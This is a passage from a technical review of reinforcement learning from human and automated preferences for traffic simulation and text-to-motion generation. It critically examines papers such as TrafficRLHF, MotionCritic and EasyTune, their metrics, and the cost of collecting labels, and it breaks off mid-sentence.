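Here $r_{\text{HF}}(S)$ is the reward model's score for rollout $S$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 for CTG. The paper calls $r$ the original loss, but training minimises a loss and maximises a reward, so one of the two presumably has its sign reversed.

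Cao and colleagues trained for 70 passes through the data with a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. They do not say what they changed, but they do say they did not use the newer fine-tuning methods for diffusion models. Anyone reproducing the work would have to guess how they computed the ratio.

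They tested CTG on 100 validation scenes under five different rules, measuring the failure rate and what they call realism deviation, with lower being better for both. Realism deviation is the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and recorded traffic for forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk.

| Rule during simulation | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Deviation before | Deviation after |
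|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Target speed | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| No collision | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 0.455 | 0.214 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Reach a waypoint | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.564 | 0.734 |

The paper's headline claim, up to 80% fewer failures, comes from the no-collision setting, which also produced the labelled rollouts. Failures fell by 53% under the rule to stay on the road and by 8% to 13% under the other three rules. With 100 scenes, those three small reductions could be due to chance, but the drop in the no-collision setting is too large to be, at more than four standard errors even on pessimistic assumptions.

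Realism deviation rose by 30% when vehicles had to reach a waypoint. Cao and colleagues suggest that guidance towards goal positions and speeds may outweigh the reward. That could explain the waypoint result, but the same should then happen under the target-speed rule, where deviation fell. They also do not report how well the tuned model follows the rules. CTG is meant to let users control traffic through these rules, so a model that crashes less but misses its waypoints would be only a partial success.

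The improvement in deviation also looks smaller when compared with an unguided model. Zhong and colleagues report a deviation of 0.396 and a failure rate of 0.301 for CTG with no rule. Adding the no-collision rule raised the deviation to 0.569 and slightly lowered the failure rate. Fine-tuning brought the deviation down to 0.376, so about 90% of the improvement reversed the increase caused by the rule. In this setting, fine-tuning removed most of the failures while keeping accelerations about as realistic as those of the unguided model.

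Cao and colleagues also tested which parts of CTG need to change. Tuning only the encoder lowered the failure rate from 0.271 to 0.176, and tuning only the decoder, which does the denoising, lowered it to 0.102. Tuning both gave the 0.054 in the table. Deviation was 0.432 with only the encoder tuned, 0.391 with only the decoder tuned and 0.376 with both. CTG already seems to have represented the scene fairly well, and more of the benefit came from changing how it used that information.

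### Two other generators

The team then used the reward model to tune two generators whose rollouts were not in its training data. *BITS* (Xu, Chen and Ivanovic, 2022) splits driving between a part that infers what a driver intends to do and a part that imitates how people drive. TrafficGen is an autoregressive model that also chooses where vehicles start. Cao and colleagues tuned only the network that sets spatial goals in BITS and the motion forecasting in TrafficGen, with larger reward weights of 0.5 and 0.3.

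They also varied the reward model, either by building it on TrafficGen's encoder instead of CTG's or by collecting new labels on rollouts from the generator they were tuning.

| Generator | Encoder in reward model | Source of labelled rollouts | Failure rate | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficGen | not tuned | | 0.39 | 1.683 |
| TrafficGen | CTG | CTG | 0.22 | 1.173 |
| TrafficGen | CTG | TrafficGen | 0.18 | 0.924 |
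| TrafficGen | TrafficGen | CTG | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| BITS | not tuned | | 0.314 | 1.220 |
| BITS | CTG | CTG | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| BITS | CTG | BITS | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| BITS | TrafficGen | CTG | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The original reward model cut failures by 44% in TrafficGen and 27% in BITS, compared with 80% in CTG. Labels on a generator's own rollouts reduced failures slightly further, by 0.04 and 0.02. These differences are too small to be certain with 100 scenes, but the deviation also improved in both cases.

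Cao and colleagues conclude that changing the reward model's architecture helps more than changing the labels. This is true for TrafficGen but not for BITS, where the TrafficGen encoder barely changed the deviation and slightly increased failures. Both results fit better with their hypothesis that a reward model works best when it represents traffic in a similar way to the generator. The TrafficGen encoder matches TrafficGen, but neither encoder matches BITS. They did not test the most obvious combination, a TrafficGen encoder trained on TrafficGen labels.

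It is also unclear how many labels the extra comparisons used. The experiments section says the team repeated the collection process for both generators, but the limitations section says they had not yet collected and labelled such rollouts. Perhaps the limitations section predates the final experiments.

### What could explain the improvement

The best argument for TrafficRLHF is that the failure rate and the deviation are calculated without the reward model, so a generator that had only learned to exploit quirks in that model would not be expected to improve on either. Failures fell under all five rules and in all three generators. The improvement also can't have come from all the cars stopping, because nearly all their accelerations would then be zero, which should have increased the deviation.

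The paper's third measure, "reward cost", is much weaker evidence because it comes from the reward model itself. Its fall from 13.21 to 3.7 for CTG mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The paper also does not explain the scale, and an average of outputs between −1 and 1 cannot reach 13. Reward cost and failures fell together when the team tuned different parts of CTG, but reward cost could rank different generators wrongly. Before tuning, BITS had a lower reward cost than CTG (12.4 against 13.21) despite more failures and more than twice the deviation.

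Even if the improvement is real, it may have little to do with human judgement. A program can detect collisions and road departures without any labels. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023) note that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach simulated drivers to avoid both, although on its own it makes them drive unlike humans. One obvious control would be to tune CTG against a simple collision penalty and compare the result with tuning on human labels. Another would be to set $\alpha$ to zero and continue the original training for the same 70 passes. Cao and colleagues report neither, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the labels.

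The reward model may also have learned the wrong thing from the labels. Whenever labellers rejected all five rollouts, it learned from pairs in which one side was recorded and the other synthetic, so it could raise its accuracy by detecting synthetic motion instead of judging behaviour. Tian and Goel demonstrated this problem by training a network to tell recorded traffic from their own model's rollouts. The network was right 83% of the time, but it relied heavily on smoothness when comparing two synthetic rollouts. It gave a zigzagging but otherwise human-like rollout a 19% chance of being preferred, and it gave an 88% chance to a smooth rollout with behaviour unlike that of human drivers, such as cars stuck on the road.

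They also trained their generator directly on pairs in which the recording was always preferred. This left its score on Waymo's realism meta-metric almost unchanged, at 0.720 compared with 0.721 before training. Training on synthetic rollouts ranked against each other raised the score to 0.739.

CTG should be less vulnerable because it converts its actions into positions with an equation of motion, whereas vehicle dynamics do not constrain Tian and Goel's rollouts. Also, only some of the pairs in TrafficRLHF contain a recording. But the realism deviation measures acceleration and jerk, which a detector of synthetic motion would also use. A reward model could therefore lower the deviation without having learned what viewers find realistic. Recorded traffic also contains very few crashes, so the drop in failures could come partly from the recordings. The number of rejected scenes would show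 how serious this problem is.

A more basic doubt is that the simulations may have differed in length. Zhong and colleagues had already published the values for BITS and the starting values for CTG under all five rules, and these match the values in TrafficRLHF to three decimals. Their simulations ran for 20 seconds each, but Cao and colleagues give 10 seconds for all their experiments. If Cao and colleagues copied the earlier values and ran only the tuned models themselves, those models had half as much time to crash.

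If the risk per second is constant, the no-collision setting's starting failure rate of 0.271 over 20 seconds corresponds to $1-\sqrt{1-0.271} \approx 0.146$ over 10 seconds. The tuned model's 0.054 would still be 63% lower. But the starting rate under the speed-limit rule would be only about 0.086, so the tuned model's 0.152 would be an increase. With the same correction, the results for target speed, waypoints and BITS would also get worse after tuning instead of better. The stated 10 seconds may also be a mistake, in which case the original comparisons hold. The improvement in the no-collision setting is large in both cases, but the claim that failures fell everywhere is true only if the 10 seconds is a mistake.

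Finally, the paper reports no new human comparison after fine-tuning. The aim was traffic that people find more realistic, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do. The team had already collected choices among 2,500 videos, so showing labellers 100 pairs of rollouts from before and after fine-tuning would have been a small task. A preference for the tuned version in 65 of the 100 pairs would have been three standard errors above chance. The test would also have addressed the concern about smoothness, because viewers could have rejected smooth but absurd traffic.

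### Later driving studies with human labels

Later researchers have mostly used human labels for other goals. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a simulated car to change lanes in either a conservative or an aggressive style. The car first learned to drive from a hand-written reward that favoured speed and penalised collisions and lane changes. People who preferred one style or the other then labelled 6,000 sets of clips, and the researchers trained a small recurrent network to recognise the preferred style. They used its output as the reward when tuning the last two layers of the driving model with PPO.

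In a test with a parked car blocking the lane, the aggressive version made 49.1% more lane changes within 40 metres of the parked car than the original model did, and the conservative version made 6.7% more beyond 40 metres. Among moving vehicles, the corresponding increases were 27.4% for the aggressive version and 35.5% for the conservative one.

However, the 40-metre threshold came from the labels. Aggressive labellers preferred a lane change closer than 40 metres in more than 85% of cases, and conservative labellers preferred one further away in more than 90%. The test therefore shows that the models learned the labellers' preferences, but a programmer could probably have produced much the same behaviour by writing the threshold into the reward. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to judge the finished models. The labellers also tended to skip clips with abnormal lane changes or possible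 collisions, so the reward model had few examples of dangerous driving to learn from.

Tian and Goel criticise both this study and TrafficRLHF for learning rewards from low-fidelity simulator data. The criticism seems fairer of this study, since only one car on its simulated road ever changes lanes. TrafficRLHF's rollouts at least continue recorded scenes on real maps.

Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *HPTP*, applied human preferences to predicting where vehicles will go. They collected about 1,500 scenes in which at least one of two prediction models had missed the recorded endpoint by more than 5 metres. Each model generated ten possible paths per scene, and labellers chose the set that was more diverse while still following driving rules. Each choice took 20 seconds on average, so labelling the dataset took about eight hours.

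With so few labels, a reward network that learned from the scenes and paths predicted only 69% of the human choices. A simpler one with 44 hand-designed inputs, such as distance from the road and error against the recording, predicted 78.5%. Combining the two raised this only to 80%.

Fine-tuning improved the prediction model slightly. In scenes where the original had failed, the endpoint error of the model's best path fell from 9.28 to 8.63 metres, but over the full validation set it stayed at 1.68 metres. Rahimi and Alahi had chosen those scenes because the original failed on them, so almost any change would tend to look like an improvement there. The reward model's inputs also include the errors they report as results, so part of the improvement comes from optimising those errors directly. Labellers had to look for diversity, and Rahimi and Alahi define a measure of it but do not report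 whether it improved.

More recent work has produced better human data on driving, though mostly for judging a single car's plan. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to choose between two paths as people would. The paper presents the model as a way to evaluate planners, but a model like this could also serve as a reward model. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out a Bradley–Terry reward model for comparisons in which annotators choose the more ethical of two rollouts. This goal differs from realism, since ordinary drivers do not always behave ethically.

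*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes Waymo's dataset of rare and difficult driving situations. At critical moments, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. With this format, several good decisions in the same scene can all score highly, but only the validation set has ratings, which leaves little for training.

*VL-DPO* (2026) describes one way around the shortage. A motion model first imitates the path that people rated highest, and then direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs ranked by a vision-language model. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) instead divides Waymo's 478 rated validation frames into 120 for training and 358 for testing. It proposes a controller that adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning guides the model's plan. On the test frames, the controller scored 8.303, which was higher than both fine-tuning against a reward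 and GRPO but only 0.067 points above the unadjusted driving model, on a scale where human ratings run from 0 to 10.

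## Human motion generated from text

Human animation researchers have collected many more preference labels than traffic researchers, and their clips are easier to judge. A text-to-motion generator, such as HY-Motion, turns a sentence like "a person walks forward, then waves" into a moving skeleton, and a viewer only has to follow one body for a few seconds. Most people notice at once if a foot slides along the floor, an arm trembles or a limb twists unnaturally. The usual automatic scores often miss these faults.

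### What the automatic scores miss

Most papers report two scores. Both rely on a pair of networks, trained on recordings and their captions, that turn motions and sentences into lists of numbers called features. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of many generated clips with those of many recordings. If the features have means $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ and covariances $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$,

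$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

and lower is better. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose 5% of the generated clips have a twisted arm that shifts the feature by one standard deviation, and everything else is perfect. FID is then about 0.003. If every clip instead differs harmlessly from the recordings by 0.3 standard deviations, perhaps because everyone walks a little faster, FID is 0.09, about thirty times as high. FID also can't identify the bad clips, and sliding feet have no effect on it unless the network's features reflect them.

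R-precision measures whether a clip fits its sentence. A program mixes the right sentence with others, usually 31, and ranks them by how close their features are to the clip's. Top-1 R-precision is the share of clips for which the right sentence comes first. The metric can miss physical errors, so a figure that floats across the room while waving can still score perfectly for "a person waves".

Programs that check for one particular fault, such as HY-Motion's penalty for foot sliding, won't catch a twisted arm.

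### Two collections of human labels

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, showed people a sentence and two clips from MotionGPT, an autoregressive generator, and asked which clip fitted the sentence better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, showed annotators four clips generated from the same prompt and asked them to pick the most natural one without seeing the prompt. Most of the clips came from MDM, a diffusion generator.

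| | Sheng and colleagues | Wang, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 3,528 pairs, of which 2,216 have a preference | 52,563 pairs from 17,521 choices |
| Labellers | Six graduate students in computer science | Ten trained annotators |
| Agreement | 84%, on 50 pairs | 90% between any two annotators on average, on 312 questions |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Not reported | 85.1% |

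The difference in the questions matters as much as the difference in size. For the prompt "run", a clip of somebody sitting down gracefully could win in the larger dataset, but the graduate students should have rejected it.

The students skipped 37% of their pairs, generally because both clips had failed. In the larger study, annotators could answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so for only 2.3% of questions.

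The 90% agreement may overstate how much people naturally agree about motion. The annotators had studied a guide to typical faults, such as drifting, stuttering and hands passing through legs, and had passed a test. An inspector checked a tenth of each batch, and the annotators had to redo any batch that differed too often from the inspector's choices. This makes the labels more consistent but pulls them towards one person's judgement. The students' 84% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between the two figures may be due to chance.

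### What the reward models learned

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model called MotionCritic with the Bradley–Terry loss. It encodes a clip, averages the result over time, and turns the average into one score. On 5,823 held-out pairs, they tested how often MotionCritic and several older measures agreed with the human choice:

| Measure | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Distance of the joints from a recording | 62.7% |
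| Jerk | 65.5% |
| Contact between body and ground | 71.8% |
| MoBERT, a network trained on ratings of 1,400 motions | 49.4% |
| MotionCritic | 85.1% |

MotionCritic's accuracy was highest on walking (94%) and lowest on eating (78%). On 603 pairs from another generator, FLAME, labelled by a different person, its accuracy was 81.4%. Its rankings are more reliable than the sizes of its scores. When the scores are converted to Bradley–Terry probabilities, their average loss is 0.55. A model that was right as often as MotionCritic, but always gave the clip it ranked higher an 85% chance of winning, would have a loss of 0.42.

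FID is missing from the table because it can't score individual clips. To compare FID with MotionCritic, the team sorted 1,190 real recordings into five groups by MotionCritic score and asked five new viewers to judge clips from different groups against each other. The viewers' ranking agreed with MotionCritic's scores but not with FID. The lowest-scoring group contained recording faults. In another test, viewers often preferred MDM's clips to recordings from the same dataset.

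Sheng and colleagues had less success with their reward model. Its loss on the training pairs fell to zero while its loss on the validation pairs rose, so it had memorised the labels instead of learning what the labellers wanted.

### Fine-tuning on human choices

Reinforcement learning with this faulty reward model pushed MotionGPT towards motion tokens to which the reference model assigned very low probability, and both the reward and the KL divergence spiked. The team found these spikes hard to prevent and recommends DPO, which doesn't need a reward model.

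The recommended version of DPO also restricts training to small matrices added to the network, a technique called LoRA. Without LoRA, top-1 R-precision was 0.394, below the untuned model's 0.405.

Sheng and colleagues had two graduate students compare clips from MotionGPT before and after DPO, using 50 prompts not used to train either version. The students preferred the tuned version more often at every level of sampling randomness. They did not judge the version trained by reinforcement learning, so the claim that DPO works better than reinforcement learning rests on automatic scores, which the team considers poor measures of human opinion.

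Wang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of MDM that takes one of 12 action labels, such as "walk" or "drink", instead of a sentence. Their program removes noise up to a randomly chosen step and then predicts the clean motion in a single jump. MotionCritic scores the prediction, and the program uses the slope of the score to adjust MDM, passing it back through that one jump only. Updates with the original training loss alternate with these. For a score $s$, the loss from MotionCritic is

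$$\phi(s) = \sigma(12 - s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would lower the scores and is presumably a typing error.) This curve is almost flat for scores far below 12, so a clip that scores 3 affects the update about 150 times as strongly as one that scores −2. The program therefore spends most of its effort on clips that are already fairly good.

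A KL penalty compares each prediction with the one from the previous update, not with the reference model's. This slows MDM's drift but doesn't limit the total drift, so the original loss remains the main constraint.

New viewers compared clips from different stages of fine-tuning and increasingly preferred the later ones, up to the last version after 800 updates. Pretraining had taken 350,000 updates, so the improvement required little additional training once the labels had been collected.

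### Three rewards at once

MotionCritic's score doesn't measure whether a motion fits a sentence, so *MotionRL* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) combines that score with two automatic rewards when tuning an autoregressive generator. One reward measures how close the generated motion's features are to the sentence's features, and the other measures how close they are to the recorded motion's features.

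MotionCritic takes joint rotations as input, but the generator outputs joint positions. The usual conversion takes more than 20 rounds of calculation per clip, which is too slow during training, so the team trained a small network to convert positions to rotations. Any error in its output also affects the reward.

The program compares several clips for the same sentence instead of adding up the three rewards. It discards a clip if another scores at least as high on all three rewards and higher on at least one. Suppose the rewards for text, closeness to the recording and perception are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for clip A, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for clip B, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for clip C. The program drops C because A scores higher on all three, and keeps A and B because each beats the other on at least one. It then updates the generator with PPO on the remaining clips. The filter is fairly mild, since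 about five out of ten clips would survive it if the three rewards were unrelated.

Top-1 R-precision rose from 0.505 for the starting model to 0.531, and FID improved from 0.099 to 0.066. The team also trained versions with only some of the rewards:

| Rewards used | Top-1 R-precision | FID | MotionCritic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 0.519 | 0.090 | 0.495 |
| Text and closeness to the recording | 0.528 | 0.064 | 0.465 |
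| All three | 0.531 | 0.064 | 0.494 |

The version with all three rewards matches or nearly matches the best result in every column, so the rewards seem to conflict little. However, none of these measures is independent of the training. The last column comes from the perception reward, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn against using MotionCritic for both fine-tuning and evaluation. R-precision and FID follow the procedure of the paper that also supplied some of the encoders for the other two rewards.

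The independent evidence is a small user study with 30 prompts. Four to six volunteers judged each comparison, and they favoured MotionRL over the other models. They gave one overall answer for text match, quality and smoothness, so the study can't show whether one of these improved at the expense of another.

### An update at every denoising step

Backpropagating a reward's gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory. *EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also barely trains the early steps, because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the later ones. If the gradient shrank by 20% at each step, the first of 50 steps would receive $0.8^{49}$, or about 0.00002, of the original.

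EasyTune updates the generator after each step instead. The program treats the current noisy motion $x_t$ as fixed, removes some noise to get $x_{t-1}$, scores the result and immediately adjusts the parameters. The slope of the new motion is then simply

$$\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial\, \pi_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t), t, c)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is one denoising step, $c$ is the sentence and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that no slope passes back through $x_t$. A 50-step motion gives 50 updates instead of one, and the program can discard each step's calculations before the next.

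Tan and colleagues update each denoising step separately, which saves memory but ignores how each step will affect later ones. Their method needs a reward for unfinished motions, so they either use a reward model that can score noisy motions or quickly predict the finished motion and score that. They point out that policy-gradient methods such as DDPO also update steps separately, but those methods weight every step by the reward of the finished motion.

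EasyTune's shortcut seems to do little harm in practice. It raised the top-1 R-precision of MLD, a diffusion model, from 0.481 to 0.581 and improved its FID from 0.473 to 0.132. DRaFT, which passes the gradient back through the denoising steps, reached an R-precision of 0.528 and an FID of 0.197 when it used all 50 steps, and 0.565 and 0.195 when it used only the last ten. EasyTune needed 22.1 GB of memory, compared with 37.3 GB for the 50-step version of DRaFT. Its gains were smaller for some other generators, such as MDM, whose R-precision rose only from 0.455 to 0.472.

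EasyTune's advertised 7.3-fold speed-up over DRaFT is based on the time each took to reach a score of 0.75 on EasyTune's own reward, which was 358 seconds for EasyTune and 2,617 for DRaFT. EasyTune reached 0.70 only 1.8 times as fast as DRaFT and barely faster than another method, AlignProp. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the chosen target, and it doesn't measure how quickly the motions improve for viewers.

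The preference pairs used to train this reward model came from a search program, not from people. The program ranks recorded motions by how well they fit a sentence. If the correct recording isn't in the top ten, the program labels it as preferred to the highest-ranked wrong one. Both motions are real, so the pairs train the reward model to judge which motion fits the sentence but include no examples of unnatural movement. The reward model may still have learned to penalise some unnatural movement, since it scored the recording above a generated clip in 48 of 50 cases when the team left the sentence blank.

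Further gains in R-precision are also hard to interpret, because EasyTune's motions already score higher than the real recordings that the captions describe, which reach only 0.511 on this dataset. The generated motions may be more typical examples of each action, or the tuning may exploit weaknesses that the reward model and the test networks share because they learned from the same captions. A user study provides some reassurance, as five people judged each clip for 100 prompts and preferred the tuned versions of both MLD and MDM.

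### What the gains cost

The two studies with human labels give the best evidence on trade-offs because they measured how much clips for the same prompt differ.

| Fine-tuned model | Match to the prompt | FID | Variety for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionGPT, reinforcement learning | 0.405 → 0.415 | 0.178 → 0.217 | 3.50 → 3.20 |
| MotionGPT, DPO | 0.405 → 0.426 | 0.178 → 0.219 | 3.50 → 2.52 |
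| MDM, 600 updates | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 2.15 → 2.42 |
| MDM, 800 updates | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.13 → 0.50 | 2.15 → 3.04 |

(The match is top-1 R-precision for MotionGPT and the share of recognisable actions for MDM, so the rows are comparable only within each model.)

DPO made MotionGPT's clips for the same sentence 28% more alike. The two students could hardly have noticed this, because they compared only one clip from each version. Variety across different sentences barely changed, from 9.39 to 9.36, because a jump still looks different from a walk. Liu et al. and Tan et al. report only variety across sentences, so their results can't show whether a sentence now produces nearly the same motion every time.

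Tuning MDM with MotionCritic eventually made it follow prompts less accurately. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tuning doesn't conflict with other qualities, citing results after 600 updates. But after 800 updates, which produced the version viewers liked best, a classifier recognised the right action in only 88% of clips. MotionCritic learned from the judgements of people who hadn't seen the prompts, so it wasn't trained to penalise a natural-looking motion that shows the wrong action. Some of the extra variety after 800 updates may consist of such mistakes.

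The opposite trade-off can occur when the reward favours matching the text. Tan and colleagues show that with too much tuning, a figure told to lift its right foot and put it down may keep lifting it. They recommend stopping early or adding a KL penalty. The penalty raised the variety of EasyTune's motions across sentences only from 9.465 to 9.482 and worsened FID from 0.132 to 0.172.

FID worsened in both studies with human labels, even though viewers preferred the tuned clips. FID is still informative because it compares whole distributions and can worsen when variety falls, even if every clip looks better. Viewers could check whether variety fell by watching several clips for the same sentence side by side, but none of these studies reports such a test.

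## How many labels are needed, and what can replace them

MotionCritic learned from more than 50,000 preference pairs, while Cao and colleagues' traffic reward model learned from about 200 human choices. Many traffic researchers now use no human labels, usually citing cost. Whether that reason holds depends on which cost they mean and how they would use the labels.

### Three meanings of sample efficiency

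Researchers call a method sample-efficient when it saves human labels, rollouts or training steps. A label takes a person's time, a rollout takes simulation, and a training step takes GPU time. A method that saves one of these often uses more of another.

Tian and Goel use no human labels to fine-tune their traffic model, but they generate 64 rollouts for every training scene and train for 200,000 steps. *RLFTSim* calls their method sample-inefficient because it generates many rollouts and trains on only some of them. *RLFTSim* generates four rollouts per scene and goes through the data once. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used human labels to improve their animation model. Their annotators made 17,521 choices, and the model then needed only 800 updates.

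*PEBBLE* (2021), a method for teaching simulated robots from human comparisons, rescores all the robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the robot can keep learning from old runs. This reduces only the number of new rollouts needed, since rescoring adds no information about what people want. In a test with a four-legged robot and 1,400 comparisons, rescoring significantly improved the robot's walking.

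### Starting from competent behaviour

Labels are wasted on an untrained robot because it produces so few behaviours worth comparing. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot that should learn to walk but at first mostly falls over. If viewers only compare standing with lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. Viewers also need to compare less obvious pairs, such as crawling forward and lying still.

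*PEBBLE* reduces this problem by letting the robot practise before any labelling, with a reward for trying new things, so the first clips people see are more varied. In the same test, the robot learned faster and ended up walking better with this practice.

A pretrained traffic generator starts out much more capable. Its cars can already follow lanes and stop for each other, so labels are needed only to correct particular faults. This may be why a few hundred choices seemed to be enough for Cao and colleagues, while Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons per Atari game. But the tasks differ in too many ways to tell how much of the difference in label numbers comes from pretraining.

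*UBP2* (2026) lists other sources of prior knowledge used in earlier work, including reward models pretrained on similar tasks, or human demonstrations combined with a pretrained model of how the environment behaves. *UBP2* uses none of them and learns its reward from scratch, which the paper presents as a more realistic test of how many labels a method needs. That makes sense for a new robot with no recordings, but traffic researchers already have large driving logs, so they would probably need fewer labels than such a test indicates.

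### Choosing which pairs to show

Some questions are hardly worth asking viewers because the reward model can already predict the answer. If the model correctly gives a 99% chance that a viewer will reject the rollout that hits a pedestrian, the viewer's answer carries 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely.

The usual solution is the one Christiano and colleagues used, which is to ask about the pairs on which several reward models disagree. *SURF* (2022), which builds on *PEBBLE*, does this with three models, and its program measures disagreement by the variance of their predictions. With invented predictions for three pairs of traffic rollouts, the variances might look like this:

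| Pair | Predicted chance that the viewer prefers the first | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth turn or collision | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| Two almost identical turns | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bold overtaking or long wait | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 |

The program would ask the viewer about the overtaking. A simpler rule, entropy sampling, picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. If this rule used the mean predicted probability, it could just as easily pick the two identical turns, where the viewer can only guess.

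In *PEBBLE*'s test with the four-legged robot, both rules worked better than choosing pairs at random. But Christiano and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks, and Kompatscher and colleagues had poor results when an algorithm chose groups of clips. So selecting clips by algorithm doesn't reliably save labels.

Pairs on which a reward model is uncertain may also be hard for people to judge. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore selects pairs whose motions are easy to tell apart, and encourages the robot to explore states that people seem to like. The paper reports promising results on six simulated and four real robot tasks. This selection rule could work poorly for traffic, because two rollouts with very different motions may be equally realistic, and a barely visible difference may determine whether a car hits someone.

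Another problem is that when a program selects many pairs at once, the 50 with the most disagreement might all concern the same question, such as how long a car should wait before turning. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose whole batches with optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing questions whose answers are most informative as a set. Several people can then label a batch at the same time. The paper proves performance guarantees under mild assumptions and reports that a small number of comparisons gave results competitive with training on the true reward.

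*SURF* also uses unlabelled pairs through semi-supervised learning. The reward model labels the pairs whose preferences it predicts with high confidence, then trains on those labels. *SURF* also creates altered copies of labelled clips, for example by shortening them. Both techniques produce more training data from the same human labels, but training on a confident wrong label reinforces the error, and shortening a traffic clip might remove the collision that explains its label.

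The lowest label counts in this literature come from simulated judges. *PB$^2$* (2025) tests its method on simple navigation tasks with budgets of only 4 to 20 comparisons, answered by a program that knows the true rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the two clips. It picks the higher one, except that it answers at random when

$$|R_1 - R_2| < \varepsilon \max(R_1, R_2)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the judge would guess between rewards of 100 and 95 but always choose correctly between 100 and 80. It never overlooks anything or changes its criteria, so the 20 answers it gave on a navigation task don't show how many human answers a model of a busy junction would need.

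Human labelling can still be quick when there is only one body to watch. Kompatscher and colleagues taught one simulated robot to stand up with 601 preference labels in about 35 minutes, another to do the splits with 616 in 40 minutes, and a third to do a double backflip with 1,032 in 34 minutes. Each label took two to four seconds on average, partly because each comparison of two groups yields several labels.

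### What it costs to rank traffic

*RLFTSim* argues that human labels are impractical for traffic because ranking one simulation can take over 40 seconds. It cites Tian and Goel for this figure, and the number does appear in their appendix. Tian and Goel had five people rank 500 pairs of simulations by realism and measured the average time per ranking:

| Road users in the scene | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
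|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per ranking | 0.7 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 42.1 |

So the figure is correct only for the most crowded scenes in the test, and it covers a pair of simulations, not one. With 20 road users, a ranking took less than ten seconds. Tian and Goel call the test an estimate made under time constraints. The shortest times are also puzzling, because if the rollouts lasted eight seconds, as in the main experiments, nobody could have watched one in 0.7 seconds. The participants may have looked at drawings of the paths or answered before the rollouts ended.

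Taking 40 seconds as given, 16 comparisons for each of 100,000 scenes would require

$$100{,}000 \times 16 \times 40\ \text{s} = 64{,}000{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 17{,}800\ \text{hours}$$

or almost nine years of work at 2,000 hours a year. At 9.8 seconds per ranking, the total would be about 4,400 hours. For their own dataset, Tian and Goel estimate 633 days for one annotator. They do not give the hours per day or the average scene size behind this estimate. Even working around the clock, at 42.1 seconds per ranking, an annotator would get through only about 81,000 scenes in that time.

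These totals are large because they assume that people rank pairs from every training scene. A team that trains its generator directly on human choices might want that many, but a reward model can learn from a sample of the scenes and score the rest. Even at 40 seconds each, 5,000 rankings would take about 56 hours, which a company that runs a fleet of test cars could easily manage. The time needed is therefore a strong reason not to label everything by hand, but only a weak reason to avoid human labels altogether.

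### Ranking rollouts by the recording

Tian and Goel let a program do the ranking. Their method, called DPA-OMF, starts with a small autoregressive traffic model of one million parameters, which has already learned from Waymo's recordings for 1.2 million steps. The method then works as follows:

1. For each training scene, the model generates 64 rollouts.
2. A program describes every road user at every time step with five features: whether it is in a collision, its distance from the road edge, its clearance to other road users, its control effort (how hard it accelerates or steers) and its speed. They have weights of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.
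3. The program computes each rollout's optimal-transport distance from the recording, which is the lowest total cost of matching their time steps.
4. The 16 nearest rollouts become the preferred ones and the 16 farthest become the rejected ones, which makes 16 pairs. The program ignores the 32 in the middle.
5. The model trains on these pairs, without a reward model and without generating anything new.

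The distance ignores the order of events. Suppose the recorded car waits for two steps and then drives at 5 m/s for two steps. If a simulated car waits for one step and drives at 5 m/s for three, three steps match and one is off by 5 m/s, so the average mismatch is 1.25 m/s. But a car that drives at 5 m/s for two steps and then stops for two has a mismatch of zero. The other features would often reveal this mistake, since the car would be at a different distance from the road edge and other vehicles when it stopped.

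The training step uses a variant of the DPO loss that can give later moves less influence:

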